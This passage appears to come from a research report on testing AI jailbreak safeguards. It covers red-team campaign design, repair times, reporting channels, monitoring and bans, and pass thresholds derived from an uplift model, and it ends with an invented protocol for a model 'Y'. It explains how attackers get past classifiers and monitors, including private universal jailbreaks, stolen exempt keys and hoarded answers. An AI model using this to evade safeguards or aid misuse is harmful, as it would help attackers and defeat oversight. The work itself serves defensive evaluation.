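| Share of variants the fix stops | Variants that fail after the fix, out of those that worked before it | Testing only the jailbreak that someone reported |
| Harmless requests newly refused | Harmless look-alikes that the old version answered and the new one refuses | Testing only everyday requests, which rarely come near the boundary |

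Developers should measure the first two delays under real working conditions, because flags are useless if nobody reads them. If a service has a million conversations a day and its monitors wrongly flag one in 1,000, reviewers receive 1,000 false alarms a day. If they can handle only 500, about 5,000 cases are waiting after ten days, and a real attack that arrives then waits another ten days unless the reviewers sort cases by urgency. A developer can measure these delays by adding test conversations to the ordinary queue without telling the reviewers.

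### Testing a repair

Clymer and colleagues also adjust how often repairs run during the test. The novice in their example can use only three answers a day, so a novice with a universal jailbreak gets three useful answers before the nightly repair. A red-teamer who gets an answer every ten minutes could finish a set of 72 requests in 12 hours, before a repair runs. The developer therefore runs the repair every 24 hours or after every three answers, whichever comes first.

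The number three assumes that the developer makes repairs every day. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers in one to ten days, but that fixing a fundamental weakness revealed by an attack may take weeks or months. If a repair takes ten days, the same novice gets 30 useful answers, so the test should allow 30 before the repair. A developer should base this number on its own record of repairs, including the slow ones.

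Strong safeguards can also make the repair process harder to evaluate, because a campaign that finds only one jailbreak gives the developer only one repair to judge. Clymer and colleagues suggest making edited copies of the jailbreak and giving each to a different red-teamer, who continues from there. This shows what might have happened if the attacker had found a slightly different version, and it gives a more stable estimate of how well the repair process works, though only for that family of attacks.

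A fix that stops all 20 variants of an attack could still miss up to about 14% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. The people who write the variants shouldn't also write the fix, and the person who found the original attack should get a fixed number of hours to adapt it.

The developer in the safety case trains its safeguards on the red team's attempts only through this repair process. Otherwise, the safeguards could get better at stopping these particular red-teamers without getting better at stopping anyone else.

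### How well fast repairs work

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), from Anthropic and elsewhere, made an early case for relying on repairs. They argued that developers had failed to build safeguards that withstand every attack, and should also learn to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They tested this with six known attack strategies on three models, including GPT-4o. They gave a defence one successful example of each strategy, and a language model wrote up to 1,000 similar ones for it to train on.

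The best of five methods retrained a classifier that screens requests. It cut the success rate of the kinds of attack the classifier had seen by 99.6%, and that of variants it hadn't seen by 93.6%. After the repair, attacks succeeded 12% of the time without the extra examples and about 1.3% with them.

Peng and colleagues also measured how many harmless requests each repaired system refused. All five methods increased refusals, though the best did so only slightly. The increases would probably be larger in real use, because the harmless requests used for training and for measurement came from the same collection of chats. The collection's makers had also filtered it for inappropriate content, so it likely contains few questions like those a vaccine researcher would ask.

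The experiment tested the repair but not the detection, because it assumed that the developer could recognise a jailbroken answer after sending it. It also used attacks that were already public. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the repair works may be able to design attacks that get past it.

A later system suggests that quick repairs are possible outside a laboratory. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier sold by the Chinese security company Sangfor. Its automated update process takes 16 to 24 hours for a new threat and needs about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. In two months, it handled 14 of 15 new threats without a person having to take over.

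Some of the paper's authors work for Sangfor. The new threats included gambling and misinformation, which are quite different from weapons development. The timing also seems to start only after staff have confirmed the threat and collected at least 30 examples of it. For a rare jailbreak, collecting those examples could take longer than the repair.

Average repair times can hide slow cases. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which describes another classifier that learns from new attacks, reports that the classifier took a median of two updates to reach its best defence, with a range of two to 38. If each update took a day, the slowest repair would take over a month. A developer should report its slowest repair as well as the typical one, since an attacker can keep using whichever jailbreak takes longest to fix.

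### Response drills

A repair process that works in an experiment can still stall in practice because a key engineer is away or nobody has the authority to tighten a classifier. Clymer and colleagues recommend that, before release, developers run drills in which staff respond to a simulated rise in risk. They describe a hypothetical developer, so they have no drill results to report.

A useful drill could start with a jailbreak that the response team has never seen. A tester uses it from an ordinary account on a test copy of the product connected to the real monitoring and review queue, perhaps on a Friday evening. The organisers record when the monitors flag it, when a person looks at it, when someone decides on a response and when the fix goes live. They then try variants of the jailbreak and rerun the harmless look-alike prompts. If the team knows the date in advance, the drill mostly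 measures its response time when fully staffed.

The developer should also run a drill for a jailbreak it can't fix quickly. Restricting access is the last resort in the safety case, so the drill should establish who can order it and how long it takes. The developer needs to measure the total response time because it affects how strong the safeguards need to be.

Some drills should begin with a report sent through the public contact form under a name the staff don't recognise. This would show whether a stranger's warning reaches anyone who can act on it.

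### How outsiders report jailbreaks

Many companies would fail that drill immediately. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 vendors in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

In *From bugs to bypasses* (September 2025), the UK Institute (AISI) and the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, examined what AI companies could borrow from ordinary software security. According to Professional Security, their advice covers both programmes that pay for reports and those that accept them without paying, and draws on the Institute's experience judging a Gray Swan contest.

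Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the two agencies recommend a clear scope, so that participants know what counts as success, and reports that are easy to track and reproduce. Developers should deal with the weaknesses they find internally before opening a programme to the public. The agencies also warned that sorting reports can take a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer.

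A reported jailbreak can be hard to reproduce because a model's answers vary. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports include how often the harmful output appears, along with the system, the time, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates. If a jailbreak works 30% of the time, an employee who tries it once will probably see a refusal and might close the case. With ten tries, the chance of seeing only refusals falls to 3%.

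*Mind the Gap* (2024) disputes software security as a model, arguing that adapting existing processes to AI is "doomed to fail", partly because nobody has settled who is responsible for a vulnerability. This is a problem for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, since a fix by one company leaves the others exposed. But it's a better reason to add a coordinator than to abandon the approach.

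In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, and Gleave complained that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies required researchers to join a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks it had already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes or had no such programme.

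Barton-Cooper had tried the route that SpaceXAI recommends. In October 2025 he emailed the company's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is a single researcher's experience, but it is similar to the drill with an unfamiliar name, and the company appears to have failed it.

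Google has defended its position by saying fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Results from Peng and colleagues support this claim for familiar kinds of attack, while Anthropic's estimate that fundamental weaknesses take weeks or months to fix gives Google some support. A slow fix is a poor reason not to accept a report, because the developer can restrict access or watch for the technique in the meantime.

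Anthropic's newer channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel doesn't cover biology.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to keep paid channels open all year and to let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix. They also propose an independent clearing house that would notify every affected company at once and publish repair times for each model. Software has had a coordinator of this kind since 1988, and in July 2026 university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI into the same system. Barton-Cooper and Gleave look for jailbreaks themselves and would benefit from better terms, but published repair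 times would help anyone who has to judge a developer's claims.

Rewards affect who hears about a jailbreak first. In May 2025, Anthropic offered $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and calculated that the top reward comes to $520 an hour for someone who finds one in 50 hours. But a bounty normally pays once, and a criminal could sell the same jailbreak to several buyers. The developer in the safety case therefore also buys jailbreaks on black markets once the price falls below what a novice might pay.

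### Where monitoring is weak

If a contract forbids a developer from storing a customer's data, real-time classifiers can still block requests, but offline monitors and human reviewers may have nothing to examine later. The developer could keep a count of flags without the text, which would be enough to close an account but not to understand a new jailbreak. It should repeat the monitoring and ban tests on accounts whose data it can't store and report those results separately, because an average over all customers would hide the difference.

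Customers with exemptions are another weak point. Anthropic lets some organisations use models without the real-time classifiers after manually checking their legitimacy and security. It pays outside firms to look for leaked login keys, especially those of exempt organisations. A criminal with an exempt organisation's key wouldn't need a jailbreak, so a ban test should include a simulated stolen key and measure how long it keeps working.

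Jailbreaks that their finders keep private are harder still. Ming and colleagues say that Sangfor's staff learn of new techniques from customers, their own red team, research papers and security forums. A private jailbreak might not reach them through any of these. Peng and colleagues note that monitoring helps most if the majority of people who find jailbreaks mean well and use methods similar to criminals'. That may hold for hobbyists and novices, but a skilled group could have its own methods and would know not to share them.

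Anthropic considers it unlikely that attackers will get sustained help through private universal jailbreaks, because its safeguards make these hard to develop. If someone does have one, the developer's best chance of catching them is for its monitors to flag a successful answer. Suppose the monitors flag 5% of successful answers, independently of each other. An attacker who needs 50 answers then has only an 8% chance of getting them all without a flag, but one who needs a single answer has a 95% chance. The 8% figure is probably too low, because a jailbreak that fools a monitor once is likely to fool it again.

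## Setting the pass-fail threshold, and how it depends on response time

A developer that closes every jailbreak within a day can accept safeguards that break more often than a developer that needs a month can. So nobody can judge a pass mark such as "at least 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak" without knowing the response time. The right mark also depends on how many people will attack the product and how much harm they could do with a working jailbreak.

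### Four kinds of pass rule

| Rule | The system passes if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Floor of known attacks | No attack from a fixed collection works reliably | Says nothing about attackers who adapt |
| Minimum effort | Skilled people need at least a set number of hours to break it | The same number of hours is a lot for one attacker and little for thousands |
| Cap on risk | The estimated harm per year stays below a limit | Several inputs are guesses |
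| Safeguard level | All the safeguards together reach the level required for a named threat actor | Nobody has settled how to combine the scores |

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard sets a minimum level of security. Timm and colleagues consider an adequate level hard to define, because attackers vary and look for the weakest link, but they find a minimum much easier. Under the standard, a model should have the defences that other developers already use against attacks anyone can find. They plan to revise the standard as attacks and defences improve, so the minimum should rise over time. But it is based on what the industry can do, and even the industry's best defences might be too weak for a very dangerous model.

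A minimum-effort rule uses what a red team measures most directly, the effort needed to break the system, but it works poorly when many people attack at once. If outsiders together spend 100 hours a day looking for jailbreaks, they will find one about once a day in a system that takes 100 hours to break.

A cap on risk takes into account the number of attackers. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compares government guidance with company policies, discusses yearly probabilities of disaster from 0.01% down to 0.00000001%. It suggests that companies set the threshold for one safety level a hundred times lower than for the next level up. These thresholds apply to the risk before safeguards, so they determine how much protection a model needs. To decide on release, the developer also has to cap the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. For example, if a model would pose a risk of 0.01%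 a year without safeguards and the developer accepts 0.0001%, the safeguards have to cut the risk by a factor of 100.

The fourth kind comes from GovAI. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* sketches how evaluators could combine results for the whole set of safeguards into "safeguard levels", then judge whether a deployment's level is adequate against different threat actors. A level would be easy for a regulator to use, but the framework is preliminary, and whether a deployment passes could depend on how the scores are combined. Suppose refusals, classifiers and identity checks each score 4 out of 4 and monitoring scores 0. The average is still 3 out of 4, even though nobody would notice a working jailbreak. Taking the lowest score gives 0, which is too harsh if the other safeguards make up for the missing monitoring.

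A developer can combine these rules by rejecting any system that falls below the floor, then using a cap on risk to work out how many hours the remaining systems must withstand.

### What companies' own policies require

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed not to deploy a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse until thorough red-teaming found "no risk of catastrophe". Experts had to test each way of offering the model, such as the API and fine-tuning, separately. The policy also called for maximum response times for jailbreaks, which made the speed of repair part of the standard. But no red team can show that there is no risk, so someone has to decide how much testing is enough.

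The wording had changed by the time of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which committed the company to keeping risks "below acceptable levels" and required the safeguards for its more dangerous models to be robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" them. In its report on those safeguards, Anthropic interpreted this as a duty to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and to put "significant obstacles" in the way. It rejected stricter readings, such as requiring safeguards that always work, as disproportionate.

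Anthropic also declined to set a numerical target, arguing that the risk can't yet be "quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". This is a fair description of the evidence, but without a number the condition is hard to fail. The report cites the four people who passed all eight questions in the 2025 public demonstration. They needed an estimated 33 hours or more each, and 50 on average, against classifiers that differed from those in the product. When Anthropic wrote its 2023 policy, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, so 33 hours was real progress. But an outsider can't tell from the policy whether ten hours would also have counted as a significant obstacle.

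Anthropic (2026) released a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The April edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centers on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review. The case for a model's safeguards presumably belongs in a risk report, then, where outside reviewers can challenge it.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes, in general terms, a condition shared by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the other policies it covers: developers set out when they will halt deployment because their safeguards are insufficient to manage the risk. A red team needs a more specific threshold, because "insufficient" could mean one jailbreak in ten hours or one in 10,000 hours.

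### The uplift model

Clymer and colleagues derive the pass mark from a cap on risk. Their uplift model estimates how much harm an AI assistant adds each year, using these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of misuse attempts in a year | Expert estimate |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Expert estimate |
| f_T(t) | How the time that attackers will spend on an attempt varies | Expert estimate |
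| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without the assistant | Expert estimate |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with the unsafeguarded assistant | Experts, using capability evaluations |
| Q | Requests a novice makes per day with the unsafeguarded assistant | Experts, using capability evaluations |
| E(r) | Total time spent evading safeguards to get r requests answered | The red team |
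| p_post(t) | Chance of success after time t with the safeguarded assistant | Calculated from the others |

In each scenario, the yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over all attackers, from those who give up after two weeks to those who continue for a year. Multiplying this average by a and D gives the expected damage. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk without any assistant, or U = R_post − R_none.

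The red team's result enters through one equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r/Q is the time an attacker would need for r requests if the assistant answered everything. At five requests a day, 100 requests take 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 30 days, the attacker needs 50 days to reach the same chance of success as 20 days without safeguards. In this model, safeguards reduce risk because fewer people will keep going for 50 days, not because they make a persistent attacker less likely to succeed.

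To see how this produces a pass mark, suppose attackers make ten attempts a year and each success causes $1 billion of damage. Attackers who get all 100 answers from the assistant have a 10% chance of success, and those who get fewer have none. Without the assistant, the same attackers would succeed 0.02 times a year on average.

| Time spent evading safeguards | Total time needed | Attackers who persist that long | Successes per year | Uplift per year |
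|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 days | 40% | 0.40 | $380 million |
| 30 days | 50 days | 10% | 0.10 | $80 million |
| 70 days | 90 days | 4% | 0.04 | $20 million |

If the developer accepts $50 million a year, safeguards that add 30 days fail and those that add 70 days pass. For a novice who works eight hours a day, 70 days is 560 hours.

The published formulas contain a misprint that users should correct. Equation 2, for the risk without an assistant, contains p_pre where the definitions call for p_none. As printed, the uplift calculation subtracts the risk with an unsafeguarded assistant instead of the risk with no assistant. In the example, an assistant with no safeguards would then have an uplift of zero, one whose safeguards add 30 days would appear to prevent $300 million of damage a year, and every system would pass.

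The full calculation isn't always necessary. Clymer and colleagues note that experts can easily judge a result where jailbreaking the assistant takes more time than its help would save. For example, if an attacker would need 50 days with the safeguarded assistant but could reach the same chance of success in 45 days with textbooks and search engines, using the assistant would waste time.

The developer also has to choose a baseline. If "no assistant" includes rival companies' badly protected models, R_none rises and the uplift shrinks. Anthropic's 2023 policy excluded other companies' language models from the comparison to avoid a "race to the bottom", and its 2025 safeguards report compares the risk with the tools available in 2023. A fixed baseline stops a developer from justifying weak safeguards by pointing to someone else's. But it can exaggerate how much risk a release adds, since attackers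 can use the rival model. A developer could calculate the uplift both ways and state in advance which result will determine whether the safeguards pass.

#### Where the model simplifies

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions, and they say that some are false but that developers can make all of them conservative:

- Novices need at least two weeks to cause large-scale harm along the chosen path.
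- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards.
- Attackers want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more.

The key equation simply adds the times together, which assumes that an attacker stops working on the weapon while looking for a jailbreak. Someone waiting three weeks for equipment can spend those weeks looking for a jailbreak, so the safeguards might add almost no delay. To be cautious, the developer could count only the evasion time that an attacker can't overlap with other work.

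A universal jailbreak violates the independence assumption. One person may spend 560 hours finding it, but once it is public, E(r) drops to almost nothing for everybody. In the example, the risk returns to $380 million a year until the developer blocks the jailbreak. A pass mark based only on one attacker's effort doesn't account for this, so Clymer and colleagues add a rule about response time.

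### The one-month grace period

The developer in the safety case promises to correct a deployment within one month of seeing that the risk is on track to exceed the threshold. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated attackers who start at different times, then made a universal jailbreak available to all of them.

In the simulation, the risk rose quickly and levelled off at a higher value. It crossed the threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared, because attackers who have just started still need weeks or months to produce a weapon. A one-month repair would therefore have come in time.

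However, the three months begin when the jailbreak appears, while the promised month begins only when the developer discovers it. The developer therefore has about two months to discover the jailbreak. If it takes ten weeks to do so and another month to fix the jailbreak, the risk crosses the threshold even though the developer keeps its promise.

The three-month figure also comes from example parameters, so a developer can't simply adopt it. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try to cause harm or when they start, which seems optimistic for a jailbreak that makes the news. If it doubled the number of attempts, the yearly risk would rise about twice as fast and cross the threshold sooner. The simulation is more cautious in assuming that the jailbroken assistant is as useful as the unsafeguarded one, because real jailbreaks often make a model's answers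 worse.

There may also be an error in the other direction. The printed pseudo-code appears to double-count the progress an attacker made before the jailbreak. If the simulation ran that way, it overstated the risk after the jailbreak. A developer building its own version should check this line before relying on the result.

Clymer and colleagues accept that a response time of a month is too long if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days. If the harm takes only an afternoon, no repair schedule is fast enough to help much, so the safeguards have to prevent even the first success.

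### From response time to red-team hours

The next calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from the safety case. Suppose a new universal jailbreak appears on average M days after the developer closed the last one, and stays open for W days on average. W runs from the first use to a working fix, as in the response tests. Each cycle lasts M + W days, so the share of time during which the system is exposed is

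exposure = W / (M + W)

To hold exposure to 5%, M must be 19 times W. A developer that responds in three days can tolerate a new jailbreak every 57 days, while a developer that needs 30 days can tolerate one only every 570 days.

The 5% threshold can be derived from the cap on risk. In the earlier example, the safeguards that add 70 days leave an uplift of $20 million a year while they work and $380 million a year while a universal jailbreak is open. If a jailbreak is open 5% of the time, the average uplift is $38 million a year, which is below the $50 million limit. The average reaches the limit when a jailbreak is open about 8% of the time.

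Attackers' days then have to become red-team hours. Let N be the number of hours that all outsiders together spend looking for jailbreaks each day. The safeguards must hold for M × N of those hours on average. A red team that finds nothing has to work three times as long to support that claim at 95% confidence, by the constant-rate bound. For a 5% exposure limit, this gives

empty red-team hours = 3 × 19 × W × N

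With N = 100 and testers who are exactly as productive as the outsiders, the formula gives these figures:

| Average response time | Days needed between jailbreaks | Outsider hours per jailbreak | Empty red-team hours needed | Cost at $115 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 19 | 1,900 | 5,700 | $0.7 million |
| 3 days | 57 | 5,700 | 17,100 | $2.0 million |
| 10 days | 190 | 19,000 | 57,000 | $6.6 million |
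| 30 days | 570 | 57,000 | 171,000 | $19.7 million |

Cutting response time from 30 days to three saves about 154,000 hours of testing, or almost $18 million. Many developers could probably improve their response team for less than that. A typical campaign supports only a weak claim on its own. A test with 4,720 hours and no finds, the estimated size of Anthropic's first bounty, supports a claim of at most one jailbreak per 1,573 outsider hours, or about one every 16 days. At that rate, the developer would have to fix each jailbreak within 20 hours to keep the system exposed less than 5% of the time. With a ten-day response, the system could be exposed almost 40% of the time.

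Better testers need fewer hours. If an hour of expert work with inside access finds as much as ten outsider hours, a three-day response requires only 1,710 expert hours with no findings, roughly twice the eight-expert budget described earlier. But the factor of ten needs its own evidence, because it changes the pass mark as much as the response time does. The pass mark also scales with N, so a product that attracts 1,000 hours of attacks a day needs ten times as much testing as one that attracts 100, even if their safeguards are identical.

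The formula uses the average response time, so a few slow repairs, such as those Anthropic expects for fundamental weaknesses, can greatly increase the required time between jailbreaks. If nine repairs take three days each and the tenth takes 60, the average is 8.7 days, and the developer needs 165 days between jailbreaks, compared with 57 if all ten took three days.

#### Long gaps and hoarded answers

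The same exposure can lead to different amounts of harm. At five requests a day, an attacker gets 15 answers during a three-day gap and all 100 during a gap of 20 days or more. So one 60-day gap is worse than twenty three-day gaps, although both total 60 days. A sensible rule limits both the longest gap and the average exposure.

This reasoning fails if attackers hoard answers. Someone who expects a jailbreak to be closed soon could ask all 100 questions on the first day and work through the answers later. Clymer and colleagues assume that novices gain little from extra answers, since they can't know what they will need to ask after an experiment goes wrong. Anthropic makes a similar assumption but is less sure of it. It acknowledges that a non-expert might quickly get a useful plan and carry it out without further help, but it considers sustained advice far more useful and provisionally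 left this route out of its main analysis. If experts think a plan made in one sitting would be enough, the developer shouldn't count fast repairs in its favor.

#### Allowing a find

A rule that fails the system after a single find will sometimes reject good safeguards. Suppose a developer with a three-day response time has to show that its system takes 5,700 hours to break on average. Even if the system actually takes 57,000 hours, a 17,100-hour campaign would fail it about 26% of the time.

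The sponsor could instead plan for about 27,000 hours and allow one find. This supports the same claim at the same confidence and lowers the chance of rejecting the good system to about 8%, but the extra testing costs around $1.1 million. The sponsor has to choose between the two rules in advance, because extending a campaign after the first find would give the system a second chance that the calculation doesn't account for.

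### Can detection replace robustness?

The exposure formula suggests that a developer could accept weak safeguards if it caught attackers quickly enough. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris argued for this in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (January 2024). They thought models no harder to jailbreak than GPT-4 or Claude 2 could be acceptable if the developer monitored users and banned the dangerous ones.

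For biology, they would remove the relevant data from the main model's training and offer biology help through a separate service. Customers would have to submit something like a passport and pay perhaps five times the normal price. Several different monitoring models would check the conversations, and human experts would audit the most suspicious ones. They would permanently ban anyone they caught seeking help with bioterrorism and refer that person to the FBI.

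The monitors can miss most harmful queries and still be likely to catch an attacker who needs many of them. Suppose developing a weapon takes 100 queries, and the monitors catch each one with a probability of only 5% while sending 0.1% of harmless queries to human reviewers. The chance of catching the attacker by the last query is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. This is a strong argument for monitoring harms that need many requests, since the developer has to catch only one.

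Redwood Research also proposes a pass rule. A red team of biology and AI experts tries to get about 50 varied bioterrorism queries answered, and the system passes if the team would almost certainly be caught. The team knows the general design of the safeguards and can practise on a copy it builds itself, and several teams should try. The monitor in the example, which catches 5% of queries, might fail this test because it would catch only 92% of attackers within 50 queries. It would have to catch about 10% of queries to catch 99.4% of attackers.

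#### When the harm comes too soon

The 99.4% figure assumes that the developer stops the attacker as soon as the monitors catch a query. Suppose the attacker sends 50 queries a day and reviewers take three days to confirm a case. The attacker will have all 100 answers after two days. The monitors will almost certainly have flagged a query by then, but the reviewers won't confirm the case in time to stop the attacker.

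Redwood Research suggests pausing users who have many queries waiting for review. This helps, but pausing an account after every flag would be hard on legitimate users. A biologist who sends 100 queries a day would trigger a false alarm every ten days on average. If the service pauses an account only at the third flag, the chance of stopping the attacker within 100 queries drops from 99.4% to 88%.

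Some harms may take far fewer queries. Greenblatt and Shlegeris mention that one to 30 very good answers could be dangerous, though they doubt that such answers would help much with bioterrorism. With the same 5% monitor, the chance of catching the attacker falls to 79% for 30 queries. Anthropic likewise says its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little guidance. For these threats, detection can help the police afterwards, but it can't replace safeguards that refuse harmful requests.

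The argument has weakened most for hacking. Redwood Research assumed that AI that wasn't far better than human hackers would mainly make their labour cheaper, so keeping damage below $100 million might only require holding criminal queries below about 100,000. With a model as skilled at hacking as Mythos 5, the damage could depend on one new flaw in widely used software, and the number of queries would be a poor guide to it.

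#### When nobody sees the jailbreak

Redwood Research itself says the scheme fails mainly if someone can jailbreak the model and also get past the monitors every time. If one attacker in ten has such a method, the overall chance of detection can't rise above 90%, however many queries attackers send.

Unseen jailbreaks also distort the exposure calculation. If nine out of ten jailbreaks are closed in three days and the tenth stays open for a year because the developer doesn't notice it, the average time open is 39 days. The developer would then need more than two years between jailbreaks to stay below 5%. This overstates the danger when only one person has the jailbreak, since everyone else still faces the full safeguards, but that person may be the kind of skilled attacker the claim is about.

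The threshold also depends on the number of attackers. Greenblatt and Shlegeris consider a case in which more than 200 people try to build a biological weapon through the service. If each has a 0.6% chance of escaping detection, the chance that at least one gets through is about 70%. They would therefore require the developer to shut the service down or make the monitoring much more reliable if there were more than three open FBI investigations into such attempts. Few other proposed pass rules allow real cases to reverse a pass after release.

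A developer should therefore count detection in its favor only when the harm needs many requests over weeks, identity checks make new accounts hard to get, and tests show that detection stops attackers before they finish. Even then, a red team has to attack the model and the monitors together, because separate tests would miss a method that defeats both.

### Are the inputs just guesses?

Four of the eight quantities in the uplift model come directly from experts' estimates, and nobody has good data on how many people try to build a pandemic pathogen each year. If the number of attempts, the damage and the chance of success could each be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27. If the model's estimate is $20 million a year, the true figure could be $540 million. Anthropic refuses to set a numerical target because of this kind of uncertainty.

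Clymer and colleagues concede much of this. They call their version "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution whenever a safety case depends heavily on its details, but they reply that an uncertain model is usually more helpful than none. Choosing a pessimistic value for every input is a poor remedy for the uncertainty, because the pessimism compounds.

Their reply is convincing about the alternative. A company that releases an AI model without an uplift model still makes assumptions about how many attackers there are and how long they will persist, but nobody can challenge those assumptions because they aren't written down. The AI Security Institute presents the safety case as one route among several. A developer could rely instead on arguments about capability or society's resilience, but those need estimates too. Hardening hospitals' computer systems, for example,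 would lower D or the chance of success in the same formula.

The developer can also reduce the uncertainty by setting the threshold as a share of the uplift that its safeguards must remove, such as at least 90%. The two most speculative inputs, the number of attempts and the damage per success, multiply every scenario equally, so they cancel out of this share. In the example, adding 30 days removes 79% of the uplift and adding 70 days removes 95%, whether there are ten attempts a year or 1,000. Meeting the 90% threshold doesn't show that the remaining uplift is acceptable, though, and for a very dangerous model it might not be.

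Experiments could replace some of the other guesses. Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to measure how much a frontier model improves people's ability to cause harm, compared with conventional tools. Such studies could help estimate p_none and p_pre. They are less useful for f_T, because when a volunteer gives up on a safe laboratory task after three weeks, that is weak evidence of how long a terrorist would continue.

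That missing number can change the verdict. The safeguards that add 70 days pass in the example because only 4% of attackers persist for 90 days. If 12% did, the uplift would be $100 million a year, twice the limit. Before the red team starts, the developer should therefore agree on a range of values that outside experts consider plausible, and then run the calculation across that range. If the system passes throughout, the uncertainty hardly matters. If the verdict changes within the range, the developer could release the model only to vetted users, or shorten its response time and calculate again.

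## Writing the protocol down, reporting the result and testing again

In this invented example, a developer wants to offer a model called Y through its public API. The developer signs the protocol below before any red-teamer sees the product. Most of the figures are also invented, but the novice's budget comes from Clymer and colleagues.

| Item | What the developer commits to |
|---|---|
| Claim | From 1 March to 31 May, a universal biology jailbreak is open on Y's public API at most 5% of the time. The attackers are lone novices with less than $30,000 who want to make a known pathogen. |
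| Configuration | Y version 1.0 with frozen classifiers and thresholds, on a new pay-as-you-go account, at the lowest reasoning level a customer can choose |
| Access | The customer's view plus a written description of the safeguards. Bans are off, and the developer claims no credit for them. |
| People and hours | Two teams of eight experts, 170 hours each over eight weeks, 2,720 hours in total. The teams don't talk to each other. |
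| Money | $115 an hour, $10,000 per expert for computing and other purchases, and a $100,000 bonus pool, about $573,000 in all |
| Request set | 72 harmful requests, 12 for each of six stages, which the safeguards' builders haven't seen, and 150 harmless look-alikes |
| Success rule | One method unlocks at least 54 requests within five tries each, from an ordinary account. Each answer is at least half as useful as the unsafeguarded model's and has no serious errors. |
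| Response time | From first use to a live fix, three days on average across all repairs and drills, and never more than ten |
| Pass rule | At most one distinct universal jailbreak, both response limits met, and no more than five look-alikes refused |
| Who decides | An outside evaluator applies the rule. A committee of the board can block a release after a pass but can't allow one after a fail. |

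The number of hours follows from the exposure formula. If outsiders spend 100 hours a day looking for jailbreaks and the developer responds in three days, a campaign that can pass with one find needs about 27,000 outsider hours to support the 5% limit. The developer assumes that an expert finds as much in one hour as outsiders find in ten, so 2,720 expert hours are just enough.

That ten-to-one ratio is the weakest number in the protocol. If an expert hour were worth only five outsider hours, the possible exposure would be 6.2% even if the red-teamers found nothing, and the claim would fail. The developer therefore has to measure the ratio before the campaign and get the outside evaluator to agree to it.

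### Three results under the same rule

| Result | Days between universal jailbreaks (lower bound) | Average response | Exposure (upper bound) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No find | 91 | 3 days | 3.2% | Pass |
| One universal jailbreak in the last week | 57 | 3 days | 5.0% | Pass |
| One narrow jailbreak that takes 25 days to fix | 91 | 8.5 days | 8.6% | Fail |

With nothing found, Y passes comfortably. The developer could have met the 5% limit with an average response time of almost five days, but it can't relax the three-day limit now that it has seen the result.

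In the second case, a tester finds a method in the last week that unlocks 58 of the 72 requests. Y still passes, because the rule allows one find. If testers find jailbreaks at a constant rate, only the number of finds and the total hours matter, so a late find is no better than an early one. The developer also couldn't advertise that Y took 2,500 hours to break, because the tester who broke it spent at most 170 hours and an outsider might start with the same idea. The developer has to fix the jailbreak before release and let the tester try to get around the fix.

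A second universal jailbreak would have cut the lower bound to 43 days and raised the possible exposure to 6.5%, which would have been a fail. Some developers would be uncomfortable releasing a product that someone had broken a week earlier. They can choose a rule that allows no finds, but only before the campaign starts.

The narrow jailbreak unlocks 11 of the 12 requests in one stage and nothing in the other five. A novice who needs help with all six stages gains little from it, so it doesn't count as a find. Y fails because fixing the jailbreak took 25 days. That breaks the ten-day limit and, averaged with three response drills that took two, three and four days, raises the average to 8.5 days. A universal jailbreak based on the same weakness could have stayed open just as long.

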